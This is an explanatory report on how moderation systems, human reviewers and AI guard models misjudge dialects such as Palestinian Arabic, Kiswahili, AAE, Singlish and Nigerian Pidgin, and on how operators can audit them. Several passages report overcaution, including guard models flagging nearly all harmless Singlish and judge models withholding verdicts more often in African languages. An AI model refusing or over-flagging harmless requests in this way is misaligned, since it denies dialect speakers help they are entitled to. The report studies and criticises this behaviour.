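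Meta commissioned *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022) from the consultancy BSR after complaints about its moderation of posts during the violence of May 2021. BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. The possible causes it listed included classifiers that may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and a failure to send posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Most Hebrew posts came from one country, and reviewers who read Hebrew were likely to know that country's context. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

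BSR did not measure how many errors came from unfamiliar dialects, but presented them as a possible cause for Meta to investigate. It noted that reviewers' mistakes probably continue to have effects after the posts are gone. Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who misread Palestinian Arabic was also training the classifier to misread it.

Meta at first promised only to assess whether it could send posts to reviewers by dialect. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta (2025) says an internal assessment found that this would make moderation of the most serious content more precise, and the company expects fewer errors. Its decision to build the system is evidence that the problem was real, but it has published no error rates from before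 or after the change to show whether the system solved it.

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), draws on interviews with moderators for TikTok and Meta, who described being confused by posts from all over the Arab world. One blamed most errors on moderators not understanding the language. New moderators had to pass a test on the various dialects during training, but this evidently didn't prevent the problem. Moderators also had little time to work out what a phrase meant. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each.

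The Kiswahili word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), moderators in Nairobi explained that contractors there had hired almost only Kenyans to judge posts from across East Africa. One former moderator would ask a quality analyst about unclear Tanzanian posts, but the analyst was also Kenyan and would tell the moderator to decide and discuss it later in training. If the decision was wrong, the moderator's score went down.

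An operator that checks reviewers by having a colleague repeat some of their decisions will miss misreadings that both people share. If two Kenyans both read "shoga" as "gay" where the writer meant something else, they would agree with each other, and the platform would record the review as accurate.

In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compare these two cases with Tamil and Quechua and conclude that reviewing unfamiliar dialects leads to many errors. The evidence is mostly testimony. The Maghrebi report drew on six moderators, who worked to strict targets and had some reason to blame their mistakes on the language. But moderators in different regions, working for different contractors, gave much the same account. None of them discussed dialects of English, and a reviewer from London would probably understand an AAE post better than a Moroccan reviewer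 would understand some Gulf Arabic. Reviewers may be less likely to ask for help with AAE, though, because they recognize all the words.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has moderators from each country review that country's posts. Digital rights activists praised the results, though Elswah gives no error rates. JamiiForums has about three million users a day and relies less on automation than the large platforms, so its approach might be too expensive for them. Matching reviewers to a single dialect could cost less. If Pidgin tweets reached the Nigerian review queue in proportion to their numbers, they would make up about 640 of the 9,200 daily reviews.

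### When the reviewer is wrong

Chow's rule for choosing the cheapest action can take reviewers' mistakes into account. Let e be the probability that a reviewer gives the wrong verdict, and assume that it is the same for harmful and harmless posts. A wrong verdict on a harmful post is a miss and a wrong verdict on a harmless one is a false flag, so the expected cost of a review becomes

$$\text{review} = C_{\text{review}} + e\,\bigl(p\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{flag}}\bigr)$$

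where p is again the probability that the post is harmful. With p = 0.3 and penalties of 10, 5 and 1, allowing the post costs 3, flagging it costs 3.5 and reviewing it costs 1 + 6.5e. A reviewer who is never wrong is clearly the best choice. Once e passes about 0.31, the platform does better to allow the post without asking anyone.

Reviewers' mistakes also shrink the range of posts worth reviewing.

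| Reviewer error rate | Review when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 and 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 and 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 and 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 and 0.38 |
| 0.35 or more | Never |

If an operator's reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time on standard English and 25 percent of the time on AAE, using one review band for all posts therefore sends many AAE posts to review with no benefit. The system should allow those with a low p rather than flag them.

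Nobody seems to have published a reviewer error rate for AAE, Nigerian Pidgin or Singlish. Agreement among the Nigerian annotators gives some idea of how well competent readers can do. Three people labeled each tweet. All three agreed on 90 percent of tweets, and one was outvoted on another 9.5 percent, so each annotator was outvoted about 3 percent of the time. But most of the tweets were plainly neutral and the annotators had detailed guidelines, so even native speakers would probably disagree more often on the doubtful posts that reach a reviewer.

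Reviewers who don't know the dialect may also make one kind of error more often than another. If they mostly mistake harmless African American English (AAE) for abuse, as the classifier does, sending them the post does little but add delay. Telling them the likely dialect might help. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, crowd workers who were told the likely dialect called fewer AAE tweets offensive.

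The formula also helps decide how long to wait for a dialect speaker. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is about 2.6 with a general reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time and about 1.3 with a dialect speaker who is wrong 5 percent of the time. The platform should wait for the dialect speaker as long as the extra delay adds less than the difference of 1.3. That might be minutes for a possible threat that people can already see, but it could be a day for a mildly rude joke.

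### Complaints and the Digital Services Act

Users can sometimes get a person to review a post the system has flagged by complaining. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (2022) makes this a right on all but the smallest platforms. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a decision such as the removal of a post. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone.

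The duty doesn't guarantee a reviewer who knows the dialect. It covers complaints and not the original decision, so a platform may still flag a post without any human involvement. Supervision by qualified staff also doesn't necessarily mean that a person reads every complaint closely, and the article doesn't mention dialects.

Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. Arabic, Tamil and Nigerian Pidgin are not official EU languages, and AAE and Singlish would count as English. A platform could therefore report thousands of English-speaking moderators, as the law requires, without employing anyone who reads Singlish.

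Appeals also help only the users who make them. BSR found that wrongful removals in May 2021 left users with strikes that made their accounts less visible, and the strikes remained unless the user appealed.

A platform can reduce the work of handling appeals by requiring more effort from the people who make them. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AppealMod* for four months in a Reddit community of over 29 million users. When banned users appealed, the researchers randomly assigned some to answer extra questions about their behavior and the community's rules before a moderator would see the appeal. About 70 percent of that group gave up. Moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group, which suggests that most of those who gave up would have had their appeals denied.

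The experiment concerned bans and did not look at dialect. People who rarely write standard English could find it harder to complete a form that asks for a written explanation, and might give up even with a good case. If they were a small minority of users, the overall number of successful appeals would barely change, so an operator who adds such questions would need to check whether dialect speakers abandon the form more often.

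### Referral to schools and the police

A mistaken referral to a school or the police is much harder to undo than a mistaken review.

An August 2025 Associated Press investigation examined software that scans pupils' school accounts and alerts staff to possible threats. In Lawrence, Kansas, the program Gaggle raised nearly 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke she made in a chat with classmates, and she spent the night in jail.

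These figures do not separate dialect from other causes of false alarms. The Tennessee case still shows the risk, because people took words that looked like a threat at face value, and they could easily make the same mistake with violent idioms in a dialect. The harm depended on how adults responded to the alert. Most of the Lawrence cases ended with school staff, who could see that there was nothing to act on.

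In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI described how it escalates chatbot conversations to human reviewers. When its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, a small trained team reads the conversation. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may inform the police. A classifier's score alone therefore can't lead to a police referral. At the time, OpenAI did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. It did not explain how it finds reviewers for dialects that the team doesn't know.

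Because real threats are rare, even reviewers who seldom make mistakes can refer more harmless users than real threats. Suppose a classifier passes 1,000 conversations to reviewers and 10 of them contain real threats. Reviewers who are wrong 2 percent of the time would refer almost all the real threats and about 20 harmless users. If they read the dialect badly and are wrong 20 percent of the time, they would refer 8 real threats and 198 harmless users.

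A company could have a speaker of the dialect read those 206 conversations before it contacts anyone. If that reader errs 5 percent of the time, independently of the first reviewers, the number of harmless users referred falls from 198 to about 10. The second reading would also dismiss a real threat in roughly one of every two or three batches, and it might take too long if a threat is imminent. The company would therefore need a dialect speaker on call before the first alert arrives.

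## Can another model, a translation or a question to the user replace the reviewer?

Few operators have a speaker of every dialect on call, and chatbot users expect a reply in seconds. A system can instead send a doubtful text to a larger model, rewrite it in standard English before scoring it, use a classifier trained on the community's own writing, or ask the user what they meant. None of these fully replaces a reviewer who knows the dialect. Models tend to make the same mistakes, rewriting can change how hostile a text is, few communities have their own classifier, and asking users what they meant shifts the extra work to them.

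### A larger model as second judge

The usual design is a cascade, in which a small classifier scores every text and a larger model judges only those on which the small one has low confidence. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) paired a guard model of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion and tested them on prompts in many languages. The prompts were not in dialects of English, so the results are only indirect evidence about dialects. F1 is again out of 100, and the average times are calculated from the researchers' measured speeds for single requests.

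| Set-up | Prompts sent to the large model | F1 | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | None | 66.2 | 0.020 s |
| Cascade, below 95% confidence | 43% | 77.4 | 0.042 s |
| Cascade, below 99% confidence | 62% | 81.1 | 0.052 s |
| Large model alone | All | 85.8 | 0.051 s |

Sending 43 percent of the prompts to the large model closed about 57 percent of the gap between the two models. A random 43 percent would have closed roughly 43 percent of it, so the small model's confidence was a fairly weak guide to which prompts needed the large model. With the higher cut-off, the cascade took as long on average as the large model alone and was less accurate. An operator who can run the large model on every text may do better without the cascade, although the small model's speed advantage could be greater under heavy traffic.

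The largest platforms can't afford to run a larger model on everything. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, in which a small model discards the low-risk videos and a larger one checks the rest. As with human review of flagged posts, a threat in dialect that gets a low score never reaches the larger model. Widening the range of scores sent to that model catches more of these misses but takes more computation. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 sends on scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, and the larger model then accounts for most of the running time.

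A second judge helps only if it is right when the small classifier is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* on a different task, grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. When the decision model Jev made one of its most confident errors, larger language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single model by more than 2.7 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human graders that no model could know. Still, if a classifier flags a harmless AAE post with 99 percent confidence, an operator shouldn't count on a larger model to disagree.

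Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among the more accurate models. A judge from another company should therefore help somewhat, but two very good models may still fail together.

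When two models agree, nothing alerts the operator to a shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addresses this by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A platform could ask its second judge to assess "this post threatens someone" and "this post threatens no one" separately. This would expose some confusion, but it would not catch a model that misreads an idiom the same way both times.

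There is little direct evidence on how well language models judge toxicity in English dialects. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on statements in 60 language varieties, including ten English dialects that a program generated from standard English. The models' accuracy in these dialects differed from their accuracy in standard English by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average. But they were largely unreliable, matching human ratings only about 49 percent of the time across all varieties. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between types of error, so a model could flag more harmless AAE and catch more toxic AAE without any change in its accuracy.

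Some larger models would make matters worse. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) asked four language models to label 200 difficult Singlish texts, 57 of them harmless. Llama 2 labeled nearly everything unsafe, even when the prompt explained Singlish slang. Its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 53 of the 57. Claude 2 flagged harmless texts much less often, and 96.7 percent of the texts it labeled unsafe were unsafe.

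Those models are from 2023, and newer ones do better. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on prompts in ten African languages. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53.1 or less, while a coin toss would score about 50. Commercial general-purpose models produced far fewer false positives and false negatives. When the existing classifier is that weak, a stronger judge has many mistakes to correct, even if it shares some of them.

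But the stronger judge may not return a verdict. Azime and colleagues also asked models to evaluate chatbots' replies to these prompts and counted how often the judgment failed or a safety filter blocked it. Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict for 10.8 percent of the harmless prompts in African languages and 3.4 percent of those in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned a verdict for every harmless prompt, but none for 36.3 percent of the harmful prompts in African languages and 5.2 percent of those in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always returned a verdict. Without a verdict, the system falls back on its default action, and with two of these three judges that would happen more often in the less familiar languages.

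### Rewriting dialect in standard English

A language model could also translate the post into standard English for the classifier to score. This should work well for the dream sentence, because the translation, "I am always happy when I wake up from a bad dream", keeps everything relevant to judging harm.

Other texts lose more when a model rewrites them. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets when they corrected their training labels. In one of their examples, "forget about yo ass" became "forget about you", which removed a swear word that had made a harmless complaint look toxic. In another, "guy" replaced the n-word spelling that ends in "-a". That is a fair paraphrase if the writer meant a friend, but it would hide an insult to a stranger. The rewrite in effect determines whether the word counts as friendly before the classifier sees the text.

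Zhou and colleagues used the translations only to change labels, and their finished classifier ran on the original tweets. It wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets. It also flagged 10.6 percent of tweets by African American authors, down from 12.6 percent, while the rate for white authors fell only from 7.2 to 6.9 percent. This narrowed the gap more than any of the automatic debiasing methods they tried. But they warn strongly against using the approach in real systems, because GPT-3 was probably trained on few varieties of AAE and can add toxic language of its own. Translating at the training stage does at least let people check the results before the classifier is used on anyone's posts.

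Translation can distort the text a classifier has to score. To build RabakBench, a test of guard models for Singapore, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,341 Singlish texts and translated each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Lost in Localization*, they report that most standard translation models either toned down toxic content or mistranslated local idioms and slang. To prevent this, language professionals spent three rounds choosing or writing 20 example translations per language for GPT-4o mini to imitate.

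Some guards did better on these translations than on the original Singlish. The F1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, rose from 81.7 in Singlish to 86.6 in Chinese, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 79.0 to 84.3 in Malay. WildGuard's fell from 78.9 to 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil. Translation therefore seems to help only if the guard handles the target language well. The experiment didn't include standard English, which most guards handle well. The guards that improved may also just have flagged more texts, which can raise F1 here because over three quarters of the texts are harmful.

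Azime and colleagues found that most models did better on the English versions of their prompts than on the African-language versions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about 15 points better. But the English versions were the originals, so the gap shows what a perfect translation could gain. A real platform would have to produce the English version itself, as with the disagreement rule for Tamil-English posts.

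Rewriting also takes more compute, because a language model must process every post before the classifier can score it. If that model can translate the dialect well, the operator could use it to judge whether the post is harmful. A translation may be more useful when shown beside the original to a human reviewer who doesn't know the dialect.

A dialect adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model to a dialect, would avoid the translation step. Chua and colleagues recommend adapters or training on local text rather than relying on translation alone, but they did not test an adapter.

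### A classifier built for the community

Singapore has a well-documented local classifier, LionGuard. Foo and Khoo trained the original version on Singlish texts from local forums because general models are unlikely to know local terms such as "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals taken from the name of a trade agreement. LionGuard outperformed widely used general services by 14 percent on their own Singlish test.

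*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes LionGuard's successor, which the Singapore government uses. An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier scores the list. The training set held only 26,207 texts, and retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. The classifier averaged an F1 score of 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, and 81.5 when trained on both. Machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples lowered the scores, so the researchers left them out.

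The table gives F1 scores on the Singlish part of RabakBench, from two papers whose test conditions may have differed slightly.

| System | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | Tan and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | Chua and colleagues |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Tan and colleagues |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | Tan and colleagues |
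| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | Tan and colleagues |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | Tan and colleagues |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | Tan and colleagues |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | Chua and colleagues |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 | Calculated |

Because 76.6 percent of the texts are unsafe, a system that flagged everything would score higher than every general guard in the table and almost as high as LionGuard 2, as the last row shows. LionGuard 2 could score 88.1 while wrongly flagging anywhere from none to almost nine in ten of the harmless texts. The score is therefore no evidence that it protects people who write harmless Singlish from being wrongly flagged.

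Low scores are more informative. OpenAI's service scored 64.0, which means it missed between 45 and 53 percent of the harmful texts, unless it did worse than flagging at random. Some of these misses may reflect differences in policy, because the largest category in RabakBench is misconduct, which includes behavior that is merely socially unacceptable.

The benchmark also favors LionGuard 2 in two ways. The same three language models labeled LionGuard 2's training data and the test texts, so it had learned to reproduce the kind of labels it was scored against. Chua and colleagues also generated about a fifth of the texts to fool five existing systems, which included the original LionGuard and the services of OpenAI, AWS and Azure, but not LionGuard 2. The original LionGuard scored below four of the five commercial services on this benchmark, despite its earlier win on its own test.

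A set of 391 cases that native speakers helped create is a fairer check. On these cases, LionGuard 2's F1 score was 8.3 percent higher than its nearest competitor's in Malay and 2.4 percent higher in Chinese, but its results in Tamil were only moderate. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that RabakBench mainly reflects how people talk to each other on forums, so its results may carry over less well to chatbots.

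Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the metro) to express frustration. In RabakBench, Chua and colleagues report that most guard models flagged the phrase as serious self-harm. One phrase doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that guard models, not just older toxicity scorers, misread local idioms.

For African languages, Azime and colleagues used the language model Grok 3 to generate scenarios for particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labeled the prompts. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter classifier that was competitive with ShieldGemma-9B, a guard more than 30 times its size, although it did worse in the African languages than in English. ShieldGemma-9B is a weak baseline, since its average F1 score in those languages was 53.1, compared with 90.6 for AfriqueQwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose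 model adapted to African languages.

The test may also be easier than real moderation. Grok 3 wrote the prompts for both training and testing, and the harmless example in the paper is a plain question about how to register a charity in Goma. A classifier could label such questions correctly and still misjudge a violent idiom. AfriGuard covers Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but not Nigerian Pidgin, so an operator who wanted a Pidgin classifier would have to look elsewhere or collect the data.

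### Asking the user, or giving a limited answer

A chatbot that is unsure about "die die must try" can ask the user what the phrase means. Asking is much less useful when the doubt is about the user's intentions, because someone who plans to do harm can give an innocent explanation.

The system must also use the user's reply. If a guard model scores an explanation in Singlish by the same rule as the original request, the explanation may trigger another question. If the chatbot only asks users to rephrase, they will learn to avoid their own variety of English. Chua and colleagues warn that overcautious systems could push people back to standard English in this way.

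People who write in an unfamiliar variety would face more of these questions. If a chatbot asked a question whenever the classifier in the Tamil-English experiment was unsure, someone making harmless requests would get two and a half times as many questions when writing in mixed language as when writing in English. For the user, a needless question is a soft refusal, though a short reply can overcome it. The chatbot could ask fewer questions if it remembered the user's explanation of a phrase for the rest of the conversation.

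Instead of asking a question, the chatbot can use safe completion, which means giving as much help as is safe rather than refusing. If a user writes "jump down MRT track" after a bad day, it could reply sympathetically about the day and add one sentence on where to find support. That sentence would be useful to a person at risk, even though it would be irrelevant to a commuter who was only frustrated.

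Suppose, as before, that fully answering a harmful request has a loss of 10 and refusing a harmless one has a loss of 5. Suppose also that a limited answer has a loss of 2 if the request is harmful and 1 if it is harmless. If p is the probability of harm, the limited answer has an expected loss of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is the lowest of the three choices when p is between about 0.11 and 0.67. A limited answer doesn't solve the problem of confident errors, because a harmless request with a score of 0.95 would still be refused.

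Azime and colleagues found some evidence that training can improve how models respond in unfamiliar languages. They trained small chat models on helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. In one example, the model declines to write a speech about an alleged coup plot but offers an overview of the region's politics. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how safely the models handled requests in African languages, and the rating rose from 50.3 to 68.7 out of 100 for Tiny Aya Earth and from 50.5 to 73.9 for AfriqueQwen3.5-4B.

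But AfriqueQwen's rating for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8. When the researchers instead trained it to state a safety verdict and a harm category before answering, its safety rating dropped to 38.5. The ratings combine harmless and harmful requests, so they don't show whether users with harmless requests would get fewer refusals.

### Delay, cost, errors and extra work

| Option | Delay | Cost to the operator | Main error | Who does the extra work |
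|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Often under a second | A fee for each text sent on | Repeats confident errors, or returns no verdict | The operator |
| Rewriting | The time to generate a new text | A language model call for each post | Softens abuse or changes the meaning | The operator, and speakers who check the translations |
| Community classifier | Almost none | Low to run, high to collect data | Weak outside its own variety; wrongful flags often unmeasured | Speakers who label texts |
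| Question to the user | Another turn of conversation | Very low | Accepts a false explanation, or the user gives up | The user |
| Limited answer | None | Training the chat model | Too little help, or slightly too much | The user, who may have to ask again |

In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models for the same judgments. An operator should therefore check that a larger model is more accurate before paying for it.

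Labeling and questions both depend on speakers of the dialect, but questions can demand much more work from them. Six people fluent in Singlish labeled 50 texts just once so that the RabakBench team could choose language models to label the rest. If a chatbot received 10,000 harmless Singlish requests a day and asked about 40 percent of them, its users would have to answer 4,000 questions every day.

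## How should an operator measure dialect errors before choosing a policy?

To find out how often its own system misjudges a dialect, an operator has to run an audit that sends harmless and harmful texts in each dialect through the system and compares the outcomes. Published error rates are not a substitute, because they come mostly from old or small systems and vary widely between classifiers.

### The steps of an audit

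Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out five steps for chatbots: choose a target, collect realistic prompts, produce a version of each prompt in every dialect, collect the replies, and compare their quality. For a harm classifier, the operator also needs labels and a record of what happens after scoring. An adapted version would be:

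1. Fix the system under test, including its version, thresholds, default action and reviewers.
2. Collect text of the kind that the system really receives, in each dialect.
3. Have speakers of the dialect label each text as harmful or harmless.
4. Run every text through the system and record the score, the action, the delay and the final outcome.
5. Compare both error rates across dialects and check whether the differences could be due to chance.

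An operator should test the deployed system itself. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, through the Amazon app, and also built a copy using another company's model. The copy matched Rufus more than 90 percent of the time on whether to express uncertainty. But a copy usually lacks the original's guardrails, and Harvey and colleagues advise against judging it on anything those guardrails affect, which includes most of what a harm audit is meant to measure.

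Dialect errors also vary with the kind of text. *DIA-HARM*, Lucas and colleagues' test of disinformation detectors, found that Twitter posts made up 33 percent of the test data but 71.7 percent of the wrongful flags that appeared only after the text was rewritten in dialect. An audit of news articles could therefore badly underestimate errors on short posts.

### Sources of test text

The aim is to compare texts that differ only in dialect, but each source of text introduces some other difference, or confound, that could produce the same result as dialect.

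| Source | Main advantage | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets sorted by a dialect model | People really wrote them | Topic, swearing, wrong dialect labels |
| Dialect tweets rewritten in standard English | Roughly the same content | Formality and profanity |
| Rule-based rewriting | Cheap, and usually keeps the harm label | Ungrammatical or unnatural text |
| Translation by a language model | Cheap, and can change vocabulary | Stereotypes, changes of tone |
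| Text by native speakers | Natural grammar and idiom | Formality and personal style |

Tweets that a model assigns to a dialect may not come from speakers of that dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined web texts with features of African American English (AAE), and its annotators judged that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51 percent of them. These texts often exaggerated the dialect. Real conversation can contain far fewer dialect features. De Timmerman and colleagues found that 37 of 100 short excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers contained none of five well-known grammatical features, such as the habitual "be". If an operator tests only posts with many dialect features, the measured error rate may therefore be higher than the rate AAE speakers usually experience. Sampling all the posts of people who say they speak AAE would avoid this bias.

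Pairing each AAE tweet with a standard English version controls for topic, but it can introduce differences in formality and profanity. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of pairs that Hofmann and colleagues had used to study dialect prejudice. Crowd workers wrote the standard English versions under instructions to expand acronyms, correct punctuation, remove emoticons and keep swear words other than the n-word. In over 10 percent of cases, the AAE tweet still contained more swear words than its rewrite. A classifier that reacted only to swearing would then seem biased against AAE.

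One remedy is to vary formality separately from dialect. In the Rufus audit, Harvey and colleagues wrote questions in standard English and five other varieties, each in four forms: as written, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typos as well. Some questions differed only in whether they included a form of "to be". Rufus incorrectly answered 6 of 108 questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?" and 25 of 36 like "This jacket machine washable?" These are shopping questions, but an operator could use the same design to find which dialect features trigger a harm classifier.

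Harvey and colleagues produced their dialect versions with Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program behind *DIA-HARM*. It always adds grammatical features that the dialect requires, adds rare ones 30 percent of the time, and adds those in between 60 percent of the time. In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) asked native speakers to check 92 of the rules, and 74 were more than 95 percent accurate, though only one speaker checked the rules for urban AAE. Speakers fully accepted only 66.1 percent of the rewritten Indian English questions, because each contained many changes. If each change has a 95 percent chance of being right, a sentence with eight independent changes has only a 66 percent chance of being entirely right.

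Rule-based rewriting may also understate the problem. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. GPT-4o solved 83.2 percent of the originals and 71.6 percent of the AAE versions. When they added AAE grammar by rule instead, models' performance fell by less, even with the heaviest rewriting. The rules did not produce phrases such as "wrap it up", which speakers used where the original said to encode an answer.

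Language models can supply such phrases, but Harvey and colleagues warn against this because models tend to exaggerate dialects. The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used too few of the dialect's grammatical features and wrote in a more positive tone than people did. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), however, model-written AAE did about as well as a human baseline. Even a slightly more positive tone could spoil a harm audit by making a threat sound like a joke. Speakers of the dialect would need to check every translation for meaning, tone and caricature. One sign of caricature, according to the rating guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), is piling up dialect features in a way no real speaker would.

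Text by native speakers is the best source, but it needs controls too. Lin and colleagues had other AAE speakers check that each rewrite sounded natural, while non-speakers and GPT-4o checked that no essential information had changed. Even so, the rewrite of one math problem replaced textbook prose with an opening of "Bet, so here's whatsup", which changes the formality as well as the dialect. An operator could control for this by asking the same writers for a casual standard English version and comparing the dialect version with that.

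### Text in Nigerian Pidgin

For Nigerian Pidgin, an operator has little choice but to rely on speakers. Multi-VALUE excludes creoles, and language models tend to write the West African Pidgin that the BBC uses for news rather than Naija, the everyday variety. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Shode and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. "Two persons in the car were injured" is "Two pesin in di car dey injured" in the BBC variety and "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" in Naija.

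GPT-4o's translations from English matched human translations into the BBC style much more closely than they matched human-written Naija. Even after GPT-4o had seen five examples, its translations scored 83.1 against the BBC style and 54.7 against Naija on a 0-to-100 scale of overlapping letters and words. The BBC style is closer to English, so a test set translated by GPT-4o would probably be too easy for a classifier trained on English. Naija has no standard spelling, so the test should keep the spellings people use.

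### Finding enough harmful posts

A random sample of posts will contain many harmless ones but few harmful ones. If Pidgin tweets are hateful as often as the Nigerian tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled (0.16 percent), an operator would need to label over 120,000 random tweets to find 200 hateful ones.

Searching for keywords takes less work than random sampling but finds a different kind of hate. In Tonneau and colleagues' keyword sample, 7.5 percent of hateful tweets contained none of the search terms, compared with 93.8 percent in the random sample. A classifier that had learned those terms would perform much better on the keyword sample than in use.

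An operator can estimate the share of harmful posts a classifier misses in a dialect by having speakers label a sample at every score level, then weighting the results by how common each level is. Suppose that 90,000 posts score below the classifier's threshold of 0.5 and 10,000 score higher. Speakers label 1,000 from each group and find 2 harmful posts in the low group and 100 in the high group. Scaled up, that gives 180 harmful posts below the threshold and 1,000 above it, so the classifier misses about 15 percent of harmful posts. Without the weights, the miss rate would seem to be 2 percent. The estimate depends on only two harmful posts in the low group, so the operator would need to label many more low-scoring posts.

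### Both directions of error

Sabadin and colleagues show that reporting only one kind of error can be misleading. They ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless cases were designed to resemble hate, for example by quoting it in order to condemn it, and the harmful cases expressed hate implicitly, without slurs or swearing. The table gives the percentage of harmless cases flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed. The Hindi test cases are written in the Latin alphabet.

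| System | English | Arabic | Romanized Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The keyword list missed all the implicit hate in Hindi because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script and matched nothing in the test. For the same reason, it flagged no harmless Hindi cases, which on its own looks like perfect fairness. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate in romanized Hindi than in any other language.

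Error rates at one threshold don't show whether another threshold would work better, so Sabadin and colleagues also calculated AUROC, the probability that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one. Averaged over nine languages, it was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger guard models. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, it was between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three models, close to chance. If AUROC is low for a dialect, changing the threshold is unlikely to help much, and the operator needs a better classifier or another judge.

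All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior, and the paper favors an approach the company is pursuing. But they tested no Tuteliq product, and they released their code and results. The guard models are meant to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy. The paper tested them on a different task, so the results don't show how well they do their usual one. Because the harmless cases were chosen to look like hate, the flag rates would be much too high as estimates for ordinary posts.

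### Gaps that arise by chance

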